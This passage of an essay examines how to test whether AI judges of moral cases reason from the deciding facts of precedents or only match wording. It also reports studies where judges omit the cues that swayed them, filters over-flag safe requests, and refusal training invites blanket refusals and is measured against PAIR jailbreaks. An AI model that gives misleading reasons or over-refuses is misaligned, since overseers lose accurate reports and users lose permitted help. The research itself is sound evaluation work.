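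Word overlap misses the connection between "ward" and "hospital". A second version of the rule can compare text embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs such as SBERT produce from text. Embeddings may also capture some of the purpose of a disclosure, so this version is a less pure measure of surface similarity. Writers can't always tell which precedent a program will rate as most similar, so a cautious researcher would count an item as a conflict item only if both versions give the wrong verdict, and would rewrite any item that fails this check.

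### What 46 out of 100 would mean

Suppose a judge gets 97 of the 100 agreement items right. On the 100 conflict items, it sides with word overlap 46 times and with the morally relevant features 54 times. (All the results in this example are invented.) Over the whole test it is right 151 times out of 200, or 75.5%. It would look even better in ordinary use if conflict cases were rare. With one conflict case in ten, its expected accuracy would be

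0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 54% = 92.7%

A developer might well accept that figure, although the judge does little better than a coin toss whenever words and facts disagree. This is why the score should come from the conflict items alone. The 95% interval for the share on which the judge sides with word overlap is

0.46 ± 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 100) ≈ 0.46 ± 0.10

or about 36% to 56%. Since this includes 50%, the test can't show whether the judge follows words more often than facts. To halve the width of the interval, the researchers would need about 400 conflict items.

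Random guessing or condemning everybody would also produce a score near 50% on the conflict items. But the judge would then get about half of the agreement items wrong, and it got only three wrong. Something about the conflict between words and facts must be causing errors.

The precedents may still not be responsible for the errors, because the conflict items could just be harder. To check, the researchers ask for verdicts on the same 100 items without precedents. Suppose the judge then makes only 12 errors. When the precedents return, 37 verdicts go from right to wrong and three go from wrong to right, for a total of 46 errors. The increase of 34 errors per hundred items, with a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 44, is strong evidence that the precedents misled the judge. If the judge had made 45 errors without precedents, the 46 errors with them would mostly reflect the difficulty of the items.

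### Four interventions

Researchers can learn more by changing one part of an item at a time. The table shows how three hypothetical judges would answer the item about the nurse and the overdose. One follows the precedent with the same deciding facts, one follows the precedent with the most similar wording, and one ignores the precedents because its training already supplies the right answer.

| Change to the item | Reasons from the precedents | Matches words | Ignores the precedents |
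|---|---|---|---|
| None | Acceptable | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Reword the precedents, keeping their deciding facts | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Keep the wording and change one deciding fact | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Reverse the precedents' verdicts | Wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Remove the precedents | Depends on its training | Depends on its training | Acceptable |

**Rewording** swaps the settings of the two precedents. A clerk now gossips about a colleague's diagnosis, and a nurse passes on the message about the assault. Each precedent keeps its deciding facts, so a judge that reasons from them has no reason to change its verdict. The word matcher switches to "acceptable", which is the right answer, but only because the precedent about a nurse now has that verdict.

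**Changing a deciding fact** means making a small edit to the new case. If the nurse tells the patient in the next bed about the overdose, instead of telling the night doctor, she reveals a secret to someone who can't treat the overdose, so the correct verdict changes to "wrong". The word matcher's verdict was already "wrong" before the edit and stays the same.

**Reversing the verdicts** is the only change that shows whether a judge reasons from precedents or ignores them. If the gossip is marked "acceptable" and the clerk "wrong", a judge that follows the deciding facts condemns the nurse, while a word matcher clears her. A sensible judge might reject such absurd precedents, and we shouldn't count that as a fault. The reversal is more useful on close calls, where a reasonable person could accept either verdict.

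**Removing the precedents** shows whether the judge reaches the correct verdict without them. If it still clears the nurse, its correct verdict with the precedents is no evidence that it drew an analogy.

AI judges can also give different verdicts on the same text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this by repeating unedited posts. A precedent test should also repeat unedited cases, so that ordinary variation isn't mistaken for the effect of an edit.

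### The same changes in refund decisions

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, made several of these changes to refund and claims decisions. They picked 65 close calls, requests that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases. In one, a customer wants a refund from Steam, an online game shop, for a game bought nine days earlier. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours, and this customer has played for three. But an update removed a feature the shop had advertised, and the policy allows a discretionary refund.

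The model saw the policy, the request and three past cases. The past cases were near-copies of the request, with a few facts changed so that the policy clearly supported either approving or denying them. For the game, the model approved the request in none of six attempts when the three past cases were marked "deny", and in all six when the same cases were marked "approve".

Across the 65 requests, the model approved the following shares. Without past cases, it approved 55.1%.

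| Decision recorded on the past cases | Facts of the past cases support approval | Facts of the past cases support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Yao and colleagues define the label effect as the average change when "approve" replaces "deny" and the facts stay the same:

½ × [(44.1 − 5.6) + (73.6 − 28.7)] = 41.7 points

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When those cases had no recorded decisions, the model's approval rate was about 26 percentage points lower if their facts supported approval than if they supported denial. Perhaps three hours of play looked excessive beside three customers who each played for less than two.

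The drop was about the same on requests that human annotators would have approved (24.6 points) as on those they would have denied (23.3), so it doesn't look like a sensible correction for real weaknesses that the past cases revealed in the requests. The annotators read the requests without knowing the experimental conditions or the expected answers. The comparison used only 39 requests, so it can't rule out a fairly large difference between the two groups.

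The table of imaginary judges leaves out this kind of contrast. If the researchers had changed the facts and the recorded decisions together, as happens when every precedent has its correct verdict, the two effects would have partly cancelled, leaving a difference of only 44.1 − 28.7 = 15.4 points. A test on disclosures should therefore also include precedents without verdicts, to measure the effect of their facts alone.

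The past cases' resemblance to the request also mattered. In a separate run, the past cases were sometimes near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Reversing their decisions then changed approval by 9 points, compared with 43 points for near-copies of the request itself. This fits surface matching, but near-copies share most of their facts as well as their wording, so the result doesn't show which of the two the model relied on. A test that varied facts and wording independently would show this. Refund policies also state their rules explicitly, which moral precedents usually don't.

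### Contrast sets

The idea of testing a model with small edits has a long history in linguistics. Gardner and colleagues turned it into a standard procedure for language datasets because they thought the usual tests had systematic gaps. Researchers normally collect a large set of examples, train a model on some and test it on the rest. If the whole collection has a quirk, a model can score better on the test by learning it. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, for instance, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one sentence follows from the other.

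Filling every gap is impossible, so Gardner and colleagues recommend having an expert make small edits to individual test items that change the correct answer. The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets all of them right. Consistency is a much stricter measure than accuracy. A judge that gives the same verdict whether the nurse tells the doctor or the patient in the next bed has 50% accuracy on the pair but zero consistency.

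The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, usually spending one to three minutes on each edit. On questions about numbers in a passage, a leading model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and it was consistent on 39% of the sets. Team members who tested themselves on items others had written lost 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four datasets they tried, so greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the model's drop.

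Their most instructive result concerns grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase after "talks" describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. A program that scored 95.7% on a standard test of sentence structure was consistent on only 17.3% of sets of similar sentences like these. Its answers seem to have depended mostly on the words before "with". An AI judge that decides a disclosure case as soon as it reaches the word "nurse" would fail in much the same way. The programs tested date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are evidence about the testing method, not about current models.

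*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) reports a similar experiment on sentence pairs. One model scored 90.4% on the original pairs but 54.3% after people revised the first sentence of each pair. Another model saw only the second sentence and still got 69% of the original pairs right, although the task was to compare the two. Removing the precedents from the disclosure test likewise shows how well a judge can do without making the comparison. Thomas and colleagues later made minimal edits to moral questions, and three team members checked every pair, but they did not vary the precedents.

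### Withholding a whole kind of case

The test so far gives the judge a precedent with the right deciding facts. To study coverage gaps, researchers have to withhold all precedents of one kind, replace them with other cases so that the number of precedents stays the same, and then test the judge on the missing kind. Withholding cases at random isn't enough, because the remaining precedents will usually include others of the same kind.

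Suppose they withhold every justified hospital disclosure from the precedents and test the judge on 50 of them. It gets 45 right when the precedents include this kind of case, 40 with no precedents at all, and 30 when the precedents cover only other kinds. These numbers are invented too. The judge does worse with the incomplete set than with no precedents, so a lack of guidance alone can't explain its errors. The remaining hospital precedents are all wrongful disclosures, and the judge has apparently learned from them that any disclosure in a hospital is wrong.

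If the researchers instead withhold precedents about disclosures that the law requires, such as a teacher's report of suspected abuse, the judge might get 40 right both with the incomplete set and with no precedents. The remaining precedents would then neither help nor hurt its accuracy. A developer should add cases to fill both gaps, but the hospital gap is more urgent because there the remaining precedents make the judge less accurate.

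Withholding every precedent from one setting also helps, as long as the same reasons appear in precedents from other settings. If no precedent takes place in a school, a judge that reasons from deciding facts can still apply the hospital and office cases to a school case, whereas a word matcher has lost the precedents with the most similar wording. Testers could use the grid that Kilov and colleagues built to choose other kinds of precedent to withhold.

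### What can spoil the test?

An edit meant to change only the surface of a case can accidentally change its morality. For example, moving the gossip from a hospital to an office also removes the nurse's professional duty of confidence, so a judge that becomes more lenient might be reasoning well. The people who checked the original items should therefore check the edited ones too, without knowing what the edit was for. If their verdict or their list of deciding facts changes, the researchers can't treat the edit as a surface change.

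*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) warns that people making minimal edits may rely on simple patterns and change only a few of the relevant features. If every writer makes a disclosure wrongful by replacing a doctor with a friend, a judge can pass by looking for the word "doctor". The test set needs edits that change consent, motive, the size of the danger and who hears the secret. It should also include wrongful disclosures to doctors, such as a nurse telling an off-duty doctor a patient's secret at a party.

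Editing can also leave traces, such as an awkward phrase where somebody replaced a word. In the 2019 sentence-pair experiment, researchers trained models to tell original texts from revised ones. The same check would work here. If a simple program can pick out the edited disclosures, a judge might be responding to the editing.

Items from a single template cause a statistical problem as well, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 100 conflict items come from ten templates with ten items each, and the judge's results within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The test then contains about as much information as

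100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 27

independent items. The interval around 46% widens from 36–56% to about 27–65%. Yao and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by calculating most of their intervals over whole policies, since requests under the same policy aren't independent.

Disputed cases are harder to score because when annotators disagree, a judge's "error" may be a reasonable opinion. Dropping them all avoids this problem but leaves an easy test, and developers want precedents mainly for hard cases. It is better to keep disputed cases in a separate set and measure only whether the judge's verdict changes. If the judge follows a look-alike precedent whichever verdict that precedent carries, we learn that the precedent sways the judge, without having to settle the case. But this measure can miss an effect when the approval rate is already close to zero or a hundred per cent. For the game refund,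 the model approved only one of six attempts without past cases, so a precedent could hardly lower its approval rate.

Public test items may end up in a model's training data, perhaps with their answers. A judge that remembers the answers can do well on the conflict items without using the precedents. Researchers can keep part of the set private and write new items for each round of testing. If a judge scores much higher on the published items than on new ones by the same writers, that suggests it had seen the published ones. Changing the names in known dilemmas offers little protection, because a model may recognise the plot.

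Even a well-made test gives stronger evidence of failure than of success. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", since no one can write every case near a given test item. A judge that passes tests set in hospitals, offices and schools may still match words when the setting is a prison.

### Why the judge's reasons are weak evidence

Asking the judge to explain its verdict would be much easier than testing it, but the explanation may not show whether the judge reasoned by analogy or matched words. A judge that condemned the nurse because her case looked like the gossip case could still explain that she had betrayed a patient's trust, and a judge that reached the same verdict after carefully weighing the patient's wishes might write the same sentence.

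Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether AI judges mention the cues that influence them. Six models chose the better of two answers or stories and gave a short reason. The researchers added invented labels, such as a date of 1950 on one text and 2025 on the other, and then swapped them. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story 71 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but never mentioned the date in its reasons. On factual questions, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points, and it never mentioned the date either. A recent date could be a legitimate reason to trust a factual answer, but it is hardly a reason to prefer a story.

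Two of the models sometimes mentioned the date on factual questions. Qwen3-235B did so 57% of the time, but only 5% of the time on stories, where its choices shifted almost as much. A developer who tested this judge only on factual questions would wrongly expect it to usually mention a cue on stories too.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examined the reasons judges give. Five small open models acted as judges and compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so neither deserved to win. The judges saw the summaries with no labels, with true labels for the kind of system that wrote each one, with false labels, or with an impressive but meaningless badge. In another condition, the researchers showed false labels first and then revealed the true ones.

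With an ordinary prompt and no labels, the judges almost always picked a winner and explained why it was better, although the researchers had made the two summaries equivalent. After seeing false labels and then the true ones, the judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. The summaries hadn't changed, so neither verdict can have depended only on the quality of the summaries.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed a great deal even when the verdict stayed the same. The average distance between the old and new explanations was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is hard to believe because, by their formula, it means that the embeddings of two short texts defending the same choice pointed in largely opposite directions. The researchers also shuffled the order of the summaries in each trial, which could alter an explanation by itself, and they give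 no confidence intervals. The results on ties and reversed verdicts are easier to interpret, but they come from small models that compared summaries, not moral cases.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission as evidence that an explanation is false. An explanation compresses a complicated computation into a few sentences, so it may be incomplete and still describe part of what happened. They gave small models questions with a hint toward an answer other than the model's first one. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the explanations didn't mention it. Yet other tests, which disrupted the reasoning or made the model unlearn individual steps, showed that many of these explanations did affect the answer, including more than half for some models.

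They also sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 explanations nearly 90% of the time. But extra samples hardly helped when the hint was metadata or a mark beside the answer. Similarities in setting and wording seem more like the mark than the professor's opinion, because nobody in the prompt offers them as a reason. A developer who reads only one explanation per verdict also wouldn't get the benefit of extra samples.

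The refund experiment shows that a model's explanation can give a relevant reason and still omit what changed the decision. After the researchers changed the past decisions to "approve", the model explained that the missing game feature was a valid ground for a refund, "as in similar past cases". The feature had been missing in every version of the request, including those that the model denied. The explanation mentions the past cases but omits that the model would have denied the request if those same cases had been decided differently.

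Explanations are still useful for deciding what to test next. If the judge says it condemned the nurse because the patient wanted secrecy, researchers can write a version in which the patient agrees to the disclosure. If the judge still condemns her, and clears her only when the gossip precedent is removed, the patient's wish was not the deciding reason.

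## What makes a judge rely less on surface resemblance?

If a judge fails such a test, the developer can start by repairing the precedents, which is usually cheaper than retraining the model. We know of no experiment that has tested the remedies below on a language model judging moral cases from precedents. The closest experiment, from 2015, tested a different kind of program on moral dilemmas. The rest of the evidence comes from studies of safety filters, chatbots and story analogies.

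### Filling the empty squares

The four disclosures include no justified disclosure in a hospital and no wrongful one in an office. The developer can add the nurse who reports the overdose ("acceptable") and the office worker who reads a colleague's messages aloud ("wrong"). Four rules about setting and purpose fitted the original precedents, and the new cases eliminate three of them:

| Rule | Add only the overdose case | Add only the office case | Add both |
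|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to prevent harm, wrong for amusement or money | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Wrong in a hospital, acceptable in an office | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |
| Acceptable only in an office and only to prevent harm | Eliminated | Fits | Eliminated |
| Wrong only in a hospital and only for amusement or money | Fits | Eliminated | Eliminated |

It takes both cases to leave the rule about purpose on its own.

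The precedents still fit rules about other features. For example, if the clerk took the message about the assault to the police, all three acceptable disclosures went to somebody with an official role (a police officer, an auditor, a doctor), and none of the wrongful ones did. A judge could follow that pattern and condemn a clerk who warns the intended victim directly. A seventh precedent in which such a warning is acceptable would eliminate this rule, but whoever writes the precedents has to think of including it.

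A new precedent removes more accidental confounds if it is a twin of an existing one, with many of the same incidental details but the opposite verdict. A precedent chosen at random only halves the expected number of confounds. For example, the developer could rewrite the gossip case so that the nurse tells the doctor about an overdose, but keep the rain, the night shift and the patient's age. No rule that uses only these shared details can get both cases right. The twin can't eliminate rules based on whatever changed along with the deciding fact, such as the word "doctor".

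A language model may not follow this logic, though. In Si and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3 didn't reliably drop an unwanted rule even when half of its examples contradicted the rule.

### Harmless twins in a safety filter

Developers can also use twins as training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter that labels requests safe or unsafe before they reach a chatbot. Its developer, Astroware AI, divided harmful requests into narrow categories and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary. For example, "accelerant", "pour pattern" and "ignition point" appear both in requests about committing arson and in harmless requests about fire investigation. Of the 1.26 million records, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests. The company applied the same disguises, such as role-play,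 to harmful and harmless requests so that a disguise would not predict the label.

The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its average F1 over seven English benchmarks was 90.9 out of 100, compared with 87.0 for the best competing filter. But the company did not report results for a version trained without the twins, so the gain might come from the amount of data, the underlying model or the detailed categories. The company also reviewed 1,420 of the filter's apparent errors. It blamed faulty benchmark labels for 77% of the missed harms but only 3% of the false alarms, so over-flagging is a real fault of the filter.

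An accident during development is better evidence that one-sided data causes surface matching. At first the company translated only the harmful requests into other languages. The filter then rated the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe, because it had learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. A developer who translated only the wrongful disclosures into Spanish could make the same mistake.

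Translating both sides reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In a multilingual test, the smaller filter flagged 22.1% of safe requests in English and 22.5% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but 68.5% in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the two high rates to thin coverage, particularly a low share of harmful examples. Its own data don't support the point about harmful examples, because their share was higher in Indic (28.7%) and Southeast Asian languages (30.1%) than in Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), where the filter did much better. Balancing the labels within each language was therefore not enough, and the cause of the remaining errors is unclear.

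### Writing down the deciding facts

If a precedent gives only a verdict, the judge has to infer the reason for it. An annotation can state the reason, for example, that a nurse's gossip about a patient was wrong because the nurse spoke for amusement to people who had no part in the patient's care. The judge can then look for those facts in the new case. The evidence that stated reasons help is modest. Explanations helped GPT-3 somewhat in Si and colleagues' experiment, but the reasons in Yang and colleagues' image precedents added little.

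An annotation can also be too narrow. Suppose the clerk's precedent is annotated "acceptable because the message revealed a planned assault". In a new case, a clerk passes on a private message showing that a manager has switched off a fire alarm. A judge that takes the annotation literally finds no assault and may decide that the precedent doesn't apply. A broader annotation, "acceptable because it might help somebody", would cover the fire alarm, but it might also cover the porter, whose sale helped him pay his rent.

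It is harder to notice when an annotation leaves out a morally relevant feature. Suppose the overdose precedent says "acceptable because the doctor could treat the patient". Another nurse announces an overdose over the hospital loudspeaker when she could have telephoned the doctor. The doctor hears her and can treat the patient, but every visitor hears her too. A judge that relied on the annotation would call her announcement acceptable. The annotation leaves out "and told no more people than necessary" because only one person heard the secret in each of the acceptable precedents.

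Annotators can look for such omissions by changing the facts one at a time and asking whether the verdict would change. When it would reverse, they can add the altered case to the precedents as a twin. They should also record the considerations that were outweighed, such as the patient's wish for secrecy, so that the judge doesn't treat them as irrelevant. This takes time, and people who agree on a verdict may disagree about the reason, as Machidon and colleagues found.

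### Generalising over several cases

A single story always contains details that don't matter, and a summary of several stories can leave them out. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, compared storing precedents as individual stories with storing them as summaries. Their program was a symbolic model of human analogy based on Gentner's theory, not a language model.

The study used eight dilemmas in four easily confused pairs. In one pair, a bomb threatens nine guests in a restaurant. Somebody could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one person, or throw one guest onto the bomb. Participants in an earlier study generally accepted the first act and rejected the second, although each kills one person and saves nine. The principle of double effect explains the difference because it permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but forbids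 harm as the means of preventing it.

The program stores each dilemma as a list of facts and merges similar dilemmas into a generalisation. It gives each fact a probability equal to the share of merged dilemmas that contain it, and ignores facts below a cutoff. For example, it ignores a bomb that appears in only one of several dilemmas but keeps the relation between the act and the death.

With the six disclosures, generalising could help only because the two new cases provide a contrast. If the program merged just the original precedents by verdict, "hospital" would have a probability of 2/2 among the wrongful cases and "office" 2/2 among the acceptable ones, so the confound would remain. Adding the two new cases lowers each of those probabilities to 2/3, while the facts about purpose stay at 3/3. A cutoff of 0.7 would then remove the settings, but a cutoff of 0.6 would keep them.

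Blass and Forbus tested the program on each dilemma with every possible set of precedents drawn from the other seven. With up to four precedents, it made no significant difference whether the program searched generalisations or individual cases. With five to seven, searching generalisations worked better, and with all seven the program solved every dilemma. Adding look-alikes with the opposite verdict slightly reduced accuracy when the program searched individual cases, but had no significant effect when it searched generalisations alone.

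An AI judge may not do as well as the program. The program received carefully prepared facts, including whether each death was a means or a side effect, so it never had to find the deciding feature in a story. It also could not give a wrong answer, because it rejected any precedent that implied something false about the new case and gave no verdict if no precedent was left. Its accuracy therefore measures how often it answered rather than how often it avoided a bad analogy.

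The third reason is that comparing against every individual case worked exactly as well as using the generalisations. The individual cases were evidently good enough as precedents, and the problem was the quick search, which selected up to three candidates by overall similarity before the program compared their structure. A developer who retrieves precedents from a large collection might therefore gain more from generalising than one whose precedents all fit in the prompt.

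### Abstracting before comparing

A language model could do the preparation that Blass and Forbus did partly by hand. Khojasteh and colleagues built such a system for story analogies. A model first splits each story into short descriptions of events, then replaces each description with a more general one, so "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "tasks workload" and "Johnny's boss offered a raise" becomes "work reward". It can also label events by their role, such as "struggle" or "gain".

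A program then matches the events of the two stories. If it pairs events a₁ and a₂ from one story with b₁ and b₂ from the other, the score for that match is

score = ½ [cos(a₁, b₁) + cos(a₂, b₂)]

where the cosine measures how similar the two descriptions are. The program combines the best compatible matches, giving each event at most one partner, and chooses the candidate story with the highest total.

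The researchers compared the original event descriptions with the general ones. Guessing would get 50%:

| | Near analogies | Far analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original events | 67% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, general descriptions | 67% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original events | 66% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general descriptions | 64% | 46% |

Abstraction roughly doubled accuracy on far analogies and lowered it only slightly on near ones. But it mainly fixed a matching procedure that had done worse than guessing. When simply asked to match the events themselves, Qwen got 52% of the far analogies right and Llama 42%, so the whole system beat direct prompting for only one of the two models.

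On the hardest items, where the choice is between a far analogy and a look-alike, even the most general event descriptions gave only 41–42% accuracy. Qwen finally did better than chance in all four categories when Khojasteh and colleagues reduced each story to a single general phrase, but less general summaries worked better for near analogies. How much detail a developer should remove therefore depends on the kind of case the judge will handle.

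Abstraction is harder to get right in moral cases. If "a nurse tells friends about a diagnosis" and "a nurse tells the doctor about an overdose" both become "worker reveals patient's secret", the abstraction makes them look alike by removing the fact that separates them morally. A safer form would require the model to state whether the patient consented, who heard the secret and what the hearer could do with it. The story system has no such moral layer, and its designers leave one to future work. Even good abstractions can fail at the matching step, because the system's similarity measure can give a high score to "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work".

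Instructions to compare stories step by step can also lower accuracy. When the researchers gave Qwen the stories as sentences and asked it to match events rather than infer each story's message, its accuracy rose from 47% to 52% on far analogies but fell from 88% to 52% on near ones.

### Letting the judge reject every precedent

A judge may do better if it is allowed to answer that no precedent applies. The developer can ask it to list the differences between the new case and each precedent, identify which verdict each difference favours, and reject the precedent if an important difference remains unanswered. If it rejects them all, it decides from a general principle or passes the case to a person.

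Judges have trouble deciding which differences between cases are important. In Zhang and colleagues' legal test, GPT-5 listed every distinction correctly but found the complete set of significant ones in only 23% of problems. The procedure must also act on a judge's rejection of a precedent. Case Law Grounding used the nearest precedent's verdict even when the judge had rejected every precedent.

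A judge that matches cases by topic and wording will also tend to abstain on the wrong ones. It treats the gossiping nurse's case as a close precedent for the case of the nurse with the overdose, so it answers confidently and gets the case wrong. Given a school case with the same deciding facts as the clerk's, it finds no similarity and abstains, although the precedent would have given the right answer. A developer who measures only how often the judge abstains will miss both errors.

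Suppose a judge labels 10,000 disclosures and follows the hospital rule. As before, it gets all 1,500 cases of the missing kinds wrong and the other 8,500 right. The table shows what happens under three patterns of abstention, with invented rates:

| | Cases sent to people | Judge's own labels | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 0 | 10,000 | 1,500 (15%) |
| Abstains on 80% of the missing kinds and 10% of the rest | 2,050 | 7,950 | 300 (3.8%) |
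| Abstains on 80% of everything | 8,000 | 2,000 | 300 (15%) |

At five minutes a case, the second judge creates about 171 hours of work and the third about 667. The third judge's own labels are no more accurate than those of a judge that never abstains, because abstaining improves accuracy only if the judge does it mainly on cases it would get wrong.

If people correctly label the 1,200 cases the second judge sends them, 80% of the labels on the missing kinds of disclosure are right. Leaving these abstentions out of the training data would save the hours spent labeling them, but the only labels left on those kinds would be 300 wrong ones, so a reward model could still learn the hospital rule.

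Falling back on a principle takes less effort than asking a person, but the answer then depends on how the model interprets the principle. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests an intermediate step for its filter, in which a larger model reviews borderline requests and people see only those that remain uncertain. This could work for moral cases if the larger model doesn't make the same mistakes as the smaller one.

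### Training on cases instead of prompting with them

A developer can also train a model to reason from cases, so that it needs no precedents in its prompt afterwards. Jin and colleagues call their version case-augmented deliberative alignment, or CADA. During training, a model reads a request together with a few simple principles and illustrative cases, writes out its reasoning, and then answers or refuses. A reward r tells the training program which outputs to make more likely:

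- r = −1 if the model complies with a harmful request
- r between 0 and 1 if it refuses, depending on the quality of its reasoning

The training also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues simplified the second part of the reward to 1 for a refusal with any reasoning and 0 for a bare refusal. They had found that the reasoning behind a correct refusal was generally sound, but under this reward a refusal with bad reasoning scored the same as one with good reasoning.

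They trained on 500 requests, all harmful. A model could therefore earn the full reward by refusing everything after a sentence of explanation, much as a judge can fit the hospital precedents by condemning every hospital disclosure. We would expect such training to increase over-refusal. Instead, the two models answered slightly more of the harmless requests in XSTest than before:

| | Llama 3, harmless requests answered | Llama 3, successful PAIR attacks | Deepthought, harmless requests answered | Deepthought, successful PAIR attacks |
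|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.0% | 44.4% | 88.8% | 84.0% |
| Imitating case-based reasoning | 85.2% | 30.5% | 86.6% | 78.6% |
| Learning to prefer it to a bare refusal | 88.8% | 37.8% | 90.8% | 81.1% |
| CADA | 89.1% | 20.4% | 91.2% | 76.2% |

CADA had the best figure in every column, though it gained only 1.1 and 2.4 points on harmless requests. Its designers credit the reward for reasoning and the penalty for drifting. But the penalty had a weight of only 0.01, against rewards between −1 and 1, so the short training may also have helped. Training was one pass through 500 requests in batches of 64, or about eight batches.

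These results can't tell us how much the cases contributed, because all three training methods used them and the researchers report no reinforcement learning with the principles alone. For imitation training, the researchers did compare cases with long rules. Cases led to fewer successful attacks on both models, but the rules behind the two sets of training answers also differed in length.

Attack success rates alone could mislead a developer. When the researchers trained Deepthought to give a stock refusal without any reasoning, PAIR attacks succeeded 51.4% of the time, far less often than with CADA, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. Similarly, a judge that condemned every disclosure would score well on a test containing only wrongful ones.

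The developer could remove this loophole by rewarding a judge only when it gets both twins right, such as the nurse who tells friends and the nurse who tells the doctor. A judge that condemned both nurses would earn half the reward if the developer scored the cases separately, but none if it scored them as a pair. Neither CADA nor the safety filter uses such a reward. The reward might teach a judge to ignore hospitals but no other surface feature, since the model that Harutyunyan and colleagues trained to ignore one background failed when a new task had a different confound.

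### Would a clear principle make the cases unnecessary?

Once a developer has filled the empty squares and annotated the reasons, the result looks very much like a rule: people may pass on private information to someone who can use it to stop a serious wrong or injury, but may not spread it for amusement or money. The developer could give the judge this rule instead of the precedents. The rule mentions no surface detail, such as a hospital, for the judge to match on. It also needs no retrieval and takes up little of the prompt.

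The 2015 experiment gives this objection some support. Every precedent came with a justification that recorded whether the victim's death was the means of saving the others. Blass and Forbus point out that their program followed the principle of double effect without being given it as an explicit rule, but whoever chose what to record already knew most of the principle and could perhaps have written it as a rule instead.

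Even a clear principle contains words that people have to learn how to apply. For example, a nurse might tell a bus company that one of its drivers has fainted twice this month. The company can stop him driving, but people could disagree about whether two fainting fits make the danger serious enough to justify the report. Defining "serious" as "grave" or "substantial" wouldn't help the judge decide. It would help to have two precedents, one in which a nurse rightly reports a driver who faints every week and one in which she wrongly reports a driver who fainted once, ten years ago. The judge would then know that the threshold lies somewhere between those two cases.

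In an example from Jin and colleagues, a computer security instructor wants students to attack a simple website that the course hosts. A rule against helping with any cyberattack would forbid the assignment. The developer could add an exception for authorised targets, but the judge would then need to know what counts as authorisation, and whether it still matters if students can easily reuse the code against real sites. A case can show how these considerations combine even if no one has yet been able to explain it in words.

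The objection still holds wherever the judge already interprets the principle correctly, because a precedent then adds no information and may introduce a misleading resemblance. A developer could start with the principle alone, find which words lead the judge to different verdicts from people's, and add pairs of cases only for those words. The rule about disclosures probably needs several pairs for "serious" but may need none for "money."
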